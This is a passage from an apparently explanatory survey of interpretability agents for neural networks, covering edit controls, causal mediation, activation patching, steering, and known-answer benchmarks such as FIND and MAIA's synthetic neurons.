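It can't rule out that the neuron reacts to any retouching near the neck, because the wall is somewhere else in the picture. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, handles this problem with two controls. The experiments test whether a model notices when an editor erases a lesion from a medical image. In one control, the same editor fills in an area of the same shape elsewhere. In the other, it fills in a ring just outside the lesion and leaves the lesion intact. The main measure is again a difference:

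$$P(\text{absent or refer} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{absent or refer} \mid \text{other area erased})$$

"Refer" means the model passes the case to a doctor. A model that reacts the same way to both edits scores zero, however cautious it is. Changing the shirt around the bowtie would be a control like the ring.

Even with good controls, one pair is not enough. Suppose the agent tries three more pictures, also invented:

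| Picture | Original | Bowtie replaced | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man by a wall | 7.1 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Waiter with a tray | 7.4 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Child at a party | 6.4 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Cat wearing a bowtie | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

The mean change is −3.8 for the bowtie edit and −0.25 for the control, so the corrected effect averages −3.55 across the four pictures. But it is about −4.6 for each of the three people and only −0.4 for the cat.

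With only the first pair, the agent would have reported "bowties" and stopped. The result for the cat suggests that the neuron also responds to something else, perhaps fur or animal faces, but the editor may have left the bowtie on the cat. The activations alone can't show which explanation is right, so a person or another model has to look at the edited picture.

### The same tests in text

Agents that study language models can run similar tests with prompts. For example, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent studied a feature that seemed to respond to the word "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos, and the results showed that the feature responds to recorded evidence, not to videos in general. The table shows, with invented sentences, how the four kinds of test could apply to this feature.

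| Kind of prompt | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "The dashcam showed the car running a red light." | Whether the feature activates without the word "video" |
| Negative | "The band released a new music video." | Whether the word "video" is enough |
| Contrastive pair | "The jury saw a recording of the robbery." / "The jury saw a drawing of the robbery." | Whether the recording matters when the rest stays the same |
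| Built to break the hypothesis | "The witness wrote down everything she saw." | Whether any kind of evidence will do |

One clear advantage of text over images is that the agent can change a single word and know that every other word is the same. The change can still have side effects, because words such as "drawing" and "recording" differ in more than one way. A more natural rewrite of a whole passage may also change its length or tone.

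*RATE* (2024) offers a way to correct for imperfect rewrites. It measures how an attribute of a text affects a reward model, which scores another model's answers. A language model rewrites each text to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. The method compares the scores of the two rewritten texts and leaves out the original. Both rewrites contain unintended changes made by the language model, so the effects of those changes should largely cancel out. An image agent could try the same thing by putting the bowtie back and comparing the two edited pictures.

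### How generators and editors fail

*Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of editing error: failing to make a requested change (an *unimplemented* change) and making one that nobody requested (an *unintended* change).

Incomplete edits and unintended changes tend to mislead an agent in opposite directions. If the editor fails to remove the bowtie, the activation stays high and the agent may drop a correct hypothesis. If the editor turns the man into a woman while changing his clothes, and the neuron really responds to men, the activation falls and the agent wrongly attributes the fall to removing the bowtie. Editing the wall as a control would not reveal this mistake, because that edit leaves the man as he was. Such controls catch side effects of editing in general but miss those specific to the edit being tested.

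MAIA's image editor, InstructPix2Pix, had trouble with changes that depend on the relative positions of objects and with unusual requests, such as replacing a person with a vase. Its image generator, Stable Diffusion, often applied an attribute from the prompt to the wrong part of the image. These errors sometimes led MAIA to a wrong description. SAIA detected most of the generator failures that Li and colleagues deliberately introduced.

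Editors have improved a lot since those early tools, but unintended changes remain common enough to matter. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) compares images before and after editing with Qwen-Image-Edit, a recent editor that follows instructions well. In one example the editor altered a woman's appearance, and in another it changed a fox, though neither was related to the instruction. Wording can matter too. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that with an older text-driven method, a small change in the prompt could decide whether an edit worked. An agent writes its own instructions, so two agents testing the same hypothesis could get different results because they phrased the edit differently.

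Some side effects come from the editing method itself, and a sharper image would not fix them. One approach pushes a picture directly towards a different classification. If the classifier relies on a spurious feature (a property that predicts the label in the training data but not in general), the push changes several attributes that tend to occur together. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) shows this on photographs of faces, where one edit changes hair colour, gender and makeup at once. The paper's method moves along one learned direction at a time, and in the examples its edits change one attribute at a time. It needs a direction for the attribute in question, which an agent with a new hypothesis may not have.

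Even a perfect edit can produce an image unlike any the target network was trained on, and the network's response may then be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. In MAIA's task of finding reliable dog-breed units, the designers told the agent not to generate close-ups or people, since the network had been trained only on images of whole dogs in five settings. But agents can't avoid unusual images altogether, because such images can help separate hypotheses, as the picture of a cat in a bowtie did in the example above.

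*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) avoids generative models when auditing a classifier because of these difficulties. When a generator produces the changed image, it is hard to tell whether the result reflects the classifier, the generator's assumptions about what images look like, or an artefact of the process. The paper's method instead builds the changes from evidence about which parts of the image the classifier depends on. The images may look less realistic, which is fine if the aim is to learn what the classifier accepts. The method is less helpful to an agent testing an idea it can state in words, such as "bowties".

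### Checking the edits

The simplest remedy is to write better instructions. MAIA's manual tells the agent to replace things and never remove them, so the agent should ask for "a plain shirt" in place of the bowtie. This avoids some failures, but the new shirt could itself change the activation, so it helps to try several replacements.

An agent can also check each edit automatically. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) use one model to find the object named in the edit instruction and another to outline it. An edit passes if a program finds that more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and less than 30% of those outside did. The researchers retry each failed edit once, which fixes about a fifth of them, and exclude the rest. On 128 edits, the check agreed with one human annotator 90% of the time and with another 95% of the time, while the two annotators agreed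 with each other 87% of the time.

The agreement is good, but the limits are loose for a study of single neurons. An edit could change a quarter of the background and still pass. The check would also miss an unwanted change inside the outline, such as a different pattern on an object that should only have changed colour.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses stricter filters. They reject an edit if more than 20% of the pixels changed or if less than half of the changed area belongs to the right object. The filters kept only 35% of the candidate pairs in one dataset and 41% in the other. In a later check of 60 of the remaining pairs, 93% of human judgements were that the editor had removed the intended object.

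The same work includes a control in which the editor is instructed to reproduce an image without changing its content. The researchers measured how far this shifted the answer probabilities of Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average shift was 0.035 for reproduction and 0.096 for removing an object. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the shifts were 0.079 and 0.138. Removing an object had an effect of its own, but reproduction alone caused a shift between a third and three-fifths as large.

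Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, found a smaller disturbance with a different editor. On the two models they checked, placebo edits moved the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. The two results suggest that an agent should measure this disturbance for its own editor and target network rather than assume it is small. Mohammad and Younis also use a control for models that answer questions. After erasing an object, they ask about it and then about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image, so any artefacts are present for both questions. This control isn't available for MAIA's usual task, because a neuron doesn't answer questions.

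If the agent throws out bad edits, the ones left are likely to involve small, separate objects that are easy to remove, so the conclusion may not extend to large objects or backgrounds. The agent should also check each edited image before measuring the activations, because if it sees the activations first, it can dismiss any inconvenient result as a bad edit.

Looking at an edited image is sometimes not enough to check that the edit worked. In Gurram's study, two trainee physicians could barely tell edited images from unedited ones, yet in 54.7% of their readings of images with an erased lesion, they still said that the finding was present. Nine leading vision-language models reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions. The physicians' readings suggest that signs of disease may have remained in some images, so the models' reports alone don't show that they were ignoring the images.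 The evidence is clearer for colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings suggested that the polyps had been erased and the leading models still reported 45% of them.

An agent can also test its conclusion on unedited photographs. Li and colleagues did this for five of SAIA's findings about CLIP and YOLOv8, an object detector, by collecting real photographs with and without the attribute that SAIA had identified. All five differences went in the same direction as with generated images, but their sizes varied. For pedestrians, the average scores with and without the attribute were 0.54 and 0.33 on generated images, and 0.49 and 0.07 on real ones. For wine glasses, the difference shrank from 0.06 to 0.01. Real photographs differ in many other ways, so they can't isolate the attribute, but errors by a generator or editor can't explain a difference between them. A finding that holds in both kinds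 of test is therefore much safer than one that holds only in edited pairs.

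## Intervening inside the network and measuring causal effects

Edited pairs and real photographs can show that a unit responds to bowties, but not that its response affects the output. Measuring that effect requires intervening inside the network. A unit whose outgoing weights were all zero could have a clear activation pattern and no effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, make a similar point about probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A probe can find information in the activations that the network never uses.

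### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. In the standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease the drug is meant to treat. Comparing patients who took the drug with patients who didn't measures the combined effect of both routes. Aspirin is the *mediator* because part of the drug's effect passes through it.

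In a network, a change to the prompt plays the part of the drug, and a component such as a neuron plays the part of the aspirin. The change can reach the output in two ways:

```
prompt  →  component M      →  output score Y
prompt  →  everything else  →  output score Y
```

Write $x$ for the original prompt, $x'$ for the changed one and $M(x)$ for the component's activation on $x$. Let $Y(x, m)$ be the output score when the network runs on $x$ with the component set to $m$. Then

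$$\text{total effect} = Y(x', M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x))$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x, M(x))$$

To measure the total effect, the experimenter changes the prompt and lets all the activations change in response. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the prompt but holds the component at its original activation. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the original prompt and changes only the component's activation, setting it to the value it would have had on the changed prompt. The experimenter can measure all three effects for the same original prompt, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

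### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues introduced this method for language models with a study of gender bias. For a prompt such as "The nurse said that", they divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". GPT-2 gave 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Because these ratios vary a lot between sentences, they expressed each effect relative to the original ratio:

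$$\text{total effect} = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

They measured a neuron's indirect effect by running the network on "nurse" with that neuron set to its activation for "man". They did this for 2,873 sentences built from 169 professions.

They also tested attention heads, which move information between word positions, on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the six most important heads were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. In a network with random weights, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads. Changing 4% of neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings or the first hidden layer.

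The heads mostly worked independently, as the sum of their separate effects was within about 11% of the effect of changing them all at once. In the same GPT-2 model, the neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3, so an agent that tested one neuron at a time would have missed nearly all of the bias.

### Activation patching, step by step

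Activation patching is the usual way to measure an indirect effect in a language model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a network that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An experiment to find where the network handles the landmark might go like this:

1. Choose a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a counterfactual prompt, "The Louvre is in".
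2. Choose a score, such as the network's raw score for "Rome" minus its raw score for "Paris".
3. Run the counterfactual prompt and save the activations.
4. Run the clean prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved value.
5. Compare the score with the scores from the two ordinary runs.
6. Repeat for other components and other pairs of prompts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −2.0 on the counterfactual. After patching one attention head, the score on the clean prompt is 1.0. The head's share of the difference is

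$$\frac{3.0 - 1.0}{3.0 - (-2.0)} = \frac{2.0}{5.0} = 40\%$$

This direction, from the counterfactual run into the clean one, is called *noising*. It tests whether the network needs the head's normal activation to keep its answer. *Denoising* goes the other way. The experimenter runs the counterfactual prompt, inserts the head's clean activation and tests whether that is enough to bring "Rome" back. Suppose this raises the score only from −2.0 to −1.5:

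| Prompt | Head's activation comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Colosseum | Colosseum | 3.0 |
| Colosseum | Louvre | 1.0 |
| Louvre | Colosseum | −1.5 |
| Louvre | Louvre | −2.0 |

The head accounts for 0.5 out of 5.0, or 10%, when measured by denoising. Both figures are correct. The head matters a lot when the rest of the network has processed "Colosseum" and only a little when it has processed "Louvre", perhaps because the head's effect depends on another component.

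Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between noising and denoising with logic gates. If a behaviour needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss components that matter.

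### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it with the one from another prompt. The simplest version sets the activation to zero. Since zero has no special meaning for most components, many researchers set it to the component's average activation over a dataset.

Ablation is less specific than patching. A network that completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" must recognise the person and work out that the answer is a country. If ablating a head breaks the completion, the head could be involved in either step. Patching in activations from "Joe Biden is the leader of" picks out components that distinguish the two people. It leaves out components that only establish that the answer is a country, because both prompts call for a country.

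In *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the personas of chat models with SAEs, the researchers prefer steering to ablation. An SAE may split one concept across several features, so the others can still produce the behaviour when one is removed, but strengthening just one can bring the behaviour out. Steering in both directions can also reveal what a feature suppresses. For instance, steering some narrative-related features negatively brought out the model's usual assistant persona.

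Choosing $\alpha$, the strength of the push, is difficult. *Many Are My Names* bases it on the feature's highest activation and describes this as a heuristic that keeps the text readable. If the push is too strong, the model may produce gibberish, fail to follow its instructions or break the required format. This is part of why Tan and colleagues regard steering as the hardest test for an agent. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that steering with the same feature can work on one input and fail or have side effects on another. Even successful steering is weak evidence that the network normally uses that feature to produce the behaviour.

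### The choice of counterfactual

The result in the 40% example applies only to the difference between "Colosseum" and "Louvre". Patching from an Italian version of the prompt would locate where the network represents the language, and might miss the head for landmarks. Results also depend on the score and the method of corrupting the prompt, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found by comparing several of each.

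The best-studied case is a circuit in GPT-2 that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked the circuit's attention heads by noising and by denoising. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the counterfactual swapped the two names. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in a larger GPT-2 it was 0.15.

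They trace the disagreement to an *interaction* between the component and the rest of the network. With $x$ as the clean prompt and $x'$ as the counterfactual, the interaction is

$$\text{INT} = Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x', M(x'))$$

This interaction equals the noising effect minus the denoising effect. In the invented example it is $3.0 + 1.5 - 1.0 - 2.0 = 1.5$, which matches 2.0 for noising minus 0.5 for denoising. It is zero if the later layers only add the two changes together. It tends to be small when the two prompts are similar, because neither the component nor the rest of the network changes much. This may also explain why the heads in the gender study seemed so independent, since that experiment changed only one pronoun.

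Making the prompts as similar as possible can hide relevant heads. Swapping the names, for example, leaves one name repeated in both prompts, so the comparison misses the heads that detect the repetition. One of these heads ranks second out of 144 by noising when the names are unrelated, but falls outside the top 26, the size of the known circuit, when they are swapped.

### Backup heads and joint interventions

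In the same circuit, "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. When researchers ablate one, other heads partly take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the replacements compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the ablated component appeared less than a third as important as it was. One name mover has the largest effect of any head when measured by denoising (2.58), but ranks twelfth when measured by noising (0.29).

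Removing more of the network can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the score by about 4.8, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.7. The other 118 heads raise the score while the circuit is intact, but push the output towards the wrong name once the circuit is removed.

Joint interventions can detect such relationships. Write $e(A)$ for the effect of ablating component A, and $e(A,B)$ for the effect of ablating both. Then

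$$J(A,B) = e(A,B) - e(A) - e(B)$$

If A and B can replace each other, ablating one does little and ablating both does a lot, so $J$ is positive. If each is useless without the other, ablating the second adds nothing, so $J$ is negative. One backup head in the GPT-2 circuit had an effect of 0.05 with the name movers intact and 0.31 once they were ablated. Three other heads labeled as backups had about the same effect either way, so they seem to work alongside the name movers rather than replace them.

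The obstacle is the number of combinations. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and larger models have many more heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that interpretability agents might help by finding components with similar roles, so researchers could test groups instead of every combination.

### Path patching

Patching a component normally affects everything after it. *Path patching* changes only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver. Suppose A affects the output and B reads from A. A's effect might pass entirely through B, or A might affect the output directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them, because patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

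Heimersheim and Nanda describe a simplified circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects everything before it. Path patching can confirm that the neuron depends on both the head and the word "Peace".

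*APP* (2025) describes an automated version that includes a head in the circuit if its effect passes thresholds that are stricter for heads further from the receiver. It needs no agent because the rule for choosing the next path is fixed.

None of these methods is enough by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends checking that they agree. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, and both results should hold on new prompts. The textbook also recommends patching unrelated activations as a control, much like editing the wall in the bowtie example.

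### Activations the network never produces

A patched network may be in a state that no real input would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with two units whose normal activations all lie within a circle of radius $r$. If a researcher takes the first unit's value from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second's from $(0, r)$, the result is $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle because it is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. They found similar departures from normal activations with three common methods, and note that some published experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

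An unusual activation produced by an intervention is often harmless. If the unusual part doesn't affect later layers, the output is the same as without it. The danger is that the activation triggers a pathway the network never uses on real inputs, and that this pathway happens to give the answer the researcher predicted.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by planting such pathways in four language models. Each hidden unit activates only above a threshold $b$:

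$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top \tilde{x} - b)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the input to a later layer, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly higher than $u^\top \tilde{x}$ ever gets on the test prompts. The models therefore behave normally until an intervention pushes $u^\top \tilde{x}$ above $b$. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to check exactly which interventions depended on them.

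The most worrying results came from distributed alignment search, a method that learns which direction to patch so that the output changes as predicted. On a pronoun task, between 81% and 100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, except with a type of pathway designed to keep every neuron within its normal range. Measuring how far the patched activation was from normal ones did not help identify the false successes, and on this task it did worse than chance.

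Liu and Chen's own check instead limits each neuron in the later layers to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the effect disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the check scored 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed neurons outside their normal range. When only the combination of activations was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

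In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions failed this check. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the search's successes on one grammar task depended on abnormal activity when Liu and Chen barred it from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. On this evidence, ordinary patching seems fairly safe from the hidden pathways the check can detect, but searching for an intervention that gives a particular answer is riskier.

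### When an agent chooses the intervention

An agent searches through many possible interventions. It can write the prompts, pick the components and set the steering strength, and it usually has a hypothesis it expects to confirm. If it tries 50 features at four strengths each and reports the best of the 200 results, that result may be due to chance or to an unusual internal state. The agent can reduce this risk by choosing the scoring method and the range of strengths beforehand, testing the best intervention on new prompts, and logging the interventions that had no effect.

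The agent's choice of prompts has a less obvious influence. An agent working from the hypothesis that a head tracks names will tend to write pairs of prompts that differ in their names, and any effect will appear to confirm the hypothesis. Varying the word order, or which name is repeated, would give the hypothesis more chances to fail. It is unclear whether current agents use this freedom well. In the comparison by Haklay and colleagues, the single pass with randomly chosen counterfactuals did as well as the agent.

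Some agents barely use internal interventions. The system by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando offers steering as an optional test and by default leaves it out when ranking explanations, so its labels mainly describe what activates a feature. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* is a research agenda without a working system. It proposes a much more ambitious agent that would compare patching, steering and permanent edits, predict the side effects of each and apply the least damaging one.

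Predicting the results of interventions would help an agent decide which ones to run. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains models to say how an output would change if someone added a feature or removed part of the input. In the input-removal task, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each to predict its own results and the other's, and found some evidence that a model has an advantage in predicting its own.

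*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) describes a system that experiments on a small artificial network with 24 components. Some components are critical, some form redundant pairs, and others form complementary pairs that work only together. Without being given these roles, the system ablates components singly and in pairs, measures how much the output changes, and fits a predictor to the results. Despite the title, a separate statistical model does the learning, and the network under study stays fixed.

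The predictor's average error on untested pairs fell from 0.034 to 0.015 as the number of tested pairs rose from 4 to 56, out of 276 possible. In a separate experiment, it got the sign of $J$ right for 58 of 60 redundant pairs, but for only 18% of the complementary ones. Adding the two single effects was far more accurate overall, with an error of 0.004 against the predictor's 0.027, because most pairs don't interact. But on a set of pairs chosen to include interactions, adding had about twice the predictor's error.

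Tomaszewski also tried choosing pairs that looked informative, such as components with similar connections or correlated activations. This worked no better than choosing at random, and with few experiments it was often worse. The rule fixed the order of the pairs in advance, so an agent that adjusts its choices in response to results might do better. But it would have to outperform both random choice and the method of adding up single effects, which takes much less compute.

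## Testing agents on systems whose function is known

Liu and Chen planted the hidden pathways themselves, so they could tell which interventions had succeeded for the wrong reason. Researchers test interpretability agents in much the same way, on systems whose function is already known. If an agent reports that a unit in an ordinary trained network responds to grass near animals, nobody has the correct description to compare it with. Published explanations by experts are an imperfect substitute because they can be incomplete, and Haklay and colleagues warn that an agent may remember them from its training data instead of working them out.

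In a known-answer test, researchers specify what a system does, build it, and let the agent experiment on it without seeing the specification. They can then check the agent's description against the specification.

### The functions in FIND

Schwettmann and colleagues built 2,275 such functions for their 2023 benchmark, FIND:

| Kind of function | Number | Simple example | What makes some of them harder |
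|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | $x \mapsto ax + b$ | Noise, a corrupted stretch, or two functions added or multiplied |
| String | 1,000 | "apple" → "elppa" | 70% combine operations, such as reversing a word and then changing "a" to "b" |
| Entity | 200 | A word → how closely it relates to plants | 60 respond to either of two concepts |
| Relation | 75 | A country → its capital | 50 have an exception, such as countries in South America |

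The complications imitate things researchers have found in trained networks, such as units that respond to two unrelated concepts. A corrupted numeric function returns roughly its average over part of its range, which can be an interval only 5 to 20 long. Another 15% of the numeric functions are small neural networks trained to approximate a formula.

The entity and relation functions, like the road transport function described earlier, run on the language model Vicuna-13B. The answer key is based on the researchers' instructions to Vicuna, which it doesn't always follow, so an agent could lose marks for accurately describing how a function behaves. Across the 140 single concepts, words that people associated with the concept scored 0.85 on average and unrelated words scored 0.08. But the related words averaged only 0.49 for "lighthouses" and 0.38 for "hiking". For one very abstract concept,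 "the relationship of an element to its class", even unrelated words averaged 0.71.

### Scoring the descriptions

For numeric functions, the agent writes code as well as a description. If $f$ is the true function and $g$ is the agent's code, the error over inputs from −128 to 128 is

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]}$$

The code counts as a success if this value is below 0.1. For string functions, the researchers run the agent's code on ten test strings and check for exact matches.

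Code can pass the numeric threshold even if it is badly wrong on a small part of the input range. In the earlier run where the agent misplaced the step, its code has an error of about 0.04 under the formula and passes, because it is badly wrong only on a stretch of about 12 in a range of 256. Code that ignores a corrupted interval of length 20 could pass for the same reason. The formula also divides by the average squared output, not by how much the output varies, so code that always returns 25 would pass when the true function is a wave between 20 and 30.

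A "unit test" scores the agent's descriptions in words. A judge model reads a description and three input-output examples, one from the true function and two from other functions of the same kind, and picks the example that fits the description. For a function that maps countries to capitals, the choices might be "Germany → Berlin", "Germany → Europe" and "ruby → red". The score is the share of correct choices over ten rounds, so guessing gives about 0.33. Schwettmann and colleagues mark any score above chance as a success in their published examples, which is a very low standard.

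The judge seems reliable. It is a version of Vicuna that the researchers trained for this task, and it chose correctly at least 95% of the time when given the correct descriptions. Its scores for entity and relation functions correlated at about 0.9 with those of human judges. The researchers also tried asking GPT-4 to compare each description directly with the correct one, but GPT-4 treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same answer.

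### GPT-4's results

GPT-4 was the best of the four models that Schwettmann and colleagues tried using to run the agent. Its code passed for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions. Its descriptions of the string functions scored much better on unit tests, at 0.82, probably because a vague description is often enough to pick the right example out of three. The researchers concluded that their best agent failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions overall.

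For the entity and relation functions, they also compared the agent with one-shot labelling from ten fixed inputs, and with an agent that saw those ten inputs before it began its own experiments:

| GPT-4's unit-test score | Agent alone | Fixed inputs only | Fixed inputs, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The comparison in the top row is uneven, so it doesn't show that experiments are useless. Two of the ten fixed words came from a list that people had written for that concept, so the one-shot labeller started with two hits. The agent had to find its own, and it tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". If one word in a hundred activates a function, the probability that 25 randomly chosen words all miss it is $0.99^{25} \approx 0.78$. An agent can therefore spend a whole run on a function for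 "arachnids and arachnology" or "The New York Times" and learn almost nothing.

This is a good argument for giving agents dataset exemplars, as MAIA's designers later did. The unit test may partly explain why experiments added nothing for entities once the agent had the fixed words. Two related words are often enough to name a concept roughly, and a more exact name doesn't raise the score when the wrong choices come from unrelated functions. Two examples are probably enough to identify a relation less often, and for relations the experiments raised the score from 0.74 to 0.92.

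GPT-4 also missed nearly all of the exceptions in the relation functions, although it was told that the usual rule might fail for some inputs. If a function returns "undefined" for countries in South America, an agent that tries Japan, France and Egypt will see nothing unusual. The scores hardly reflect this failure, because only two of the ten test examples came from the exception. GPT-4 even scored slightly better on relations with an exception than on those without one. A judge given the description "maps countries to capitals" could also get those two examples right by accident, since "Peru → undefined" is still the best match when the alternatives are about gemstones. In a real network, an exception like this could be a bias learned from the training data, and the most important thing for an agent to find.

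### Newer models on similar problems

GPT-4's scores on FIND are now mainly of historical interest. There seems to be no published rerun with models from 2025 or 2026, but several newer benchmarks also require a model to work out a hidden function by experiment.

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested whether choosing its own experiments helps a language model work out a hidden function. The functions were short programs on lists, rules for which strings are allowed, and an equation from economics. When GPT-4o only read randomly chosen examples, it stopped improving after about ten. Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each possible function as examples arrive, kept improving. GPT-4o also kept improving when it could choose its own queries.

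They then gave the data from those queries to another copy of GPT-4o, which did worse than the copy that had chosen the queries. Better data therefore can't account for the whole benefit, and giving an agent's results to a one-shot labeller may not be enough to match the agent. But the second copy also skipped the written analysis between queries, so the benefit could come from reasoning in stages as much as from choosing the experiments.

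Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, gave 19 models a limited number of queries to work out 96 hidden systems, including ciphers and logic circuits. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored over 70% on most of the easy systems and around 40% on most of the hard ones. The models shared a weakness in planning which queries to make, much as in FIND. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, uses text games with hidden rules. According to *Schema* (2026), the strongest model won 71.4% of all the games and 40% of those on the two hardest levels, while each game was solved by at least one person on their first attempt.

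The most recent evidence comes from *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), which uses 80 hidden systems simulated from fields such as ecology and mechanics. Many have variables that the agent can't measure directly. The agent has a limited budget for experiments and writes equations, and a separate program estimates the coefficients. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models each solved 17 to 24. The standard for solving a system is much stricter than in FIND. *Unsatz* divides the error by how much the system varies, and the equations must also predict unfamiliar interventions, much longer runs and inputs outside the usual range.

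In 268 of 490 failed attempts, the correct equations would have passed if the program had fitted them to the data the agent had already collected, so most failures had little to do with narrow search. Better data rarely made wrong equations pass. Ji and colleagues refitted other agents' failed equations to GPT-6 Astra's data on systems it had solved, and only 11 of 197 passed. Agents also tended to choose revisions that fitted the existing data more closely over ones that predicted better.

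This suggests that interpreting results is now a bigger obstacle for the best models than collecting them. The comparison with FIND is loose, however, because an agent in *Unsatz* starts with a list of what it can measure and change, which makes the search much easier than guessing a hidden concept from all the words in English.

### MAIA's synthetic neurons

For images, MAIA's designers built 85 *synthetic neurons*, programs that behave like neurons and respond to concepts the designers chose. Each combines two existing models. Grounding DINO looks for an object that matches a written phrase, and SAM outlines what it finds. The synthetic neuron returns a masked image, as a real unit does in MAIA's `System` class, and uses the detector's confidence as its activation. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the confidence scores for concepts A and B, the activations work like this:

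| Type | Example | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Single concept | Stripes | $s_A$ |
| Either-or | Truck or train | The average of $s_A$ and $s_B$ if both are present, otherwise the score of the one that is |
| Conditional | Dog, but only with a leash | $s_A$ if B is also present, otherwise no response |

Under the either-or rule, adding a second object can lower the neuron's activation. If a truck scores 0.9 on its own and an agent adds a train that scores 0.5, the activation falls to 0.7, and the agent could reasonably suspect that trains suppress the neuron.

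Human judges saw the correct label for a neuron and two descriptions of the neuron, one from MAIA and one from MILAN, the one-shot labeller, and chose the description that better matched the label. They preferred MAIA's description in 73% of choices. The concepts came from the collection of human descriptions that Hernandez and colleagues had used to train MILAN, which should have helped MILAN if anything.

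Human experts using MAIA's tools also described a quarter of the neurons. The judges preferred the experts to MILAN in 83% of choices, and MAIA to the experts in 53%. The designers call the 53% a slight preference for MAIA and give a margin of error of 0.001, which looks far too small. About 21 neurons with ten judges each would give about 210 choices, and a simple calculation then puts the margin at about 0.07, or 7 percentage points. Judges also tend to agree about the same neuron, which would widen the margin further. MAIA could therefore be as good as the experts, or somewhat better or worse.

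A forced choice also requires a judge to pick a winner even if both descriptions are wrong. So these results show that MAIA's labels are usually closer to the truth than MILAN's, but not how often MAIA's labels are correct.

### Circuits compiled from programs

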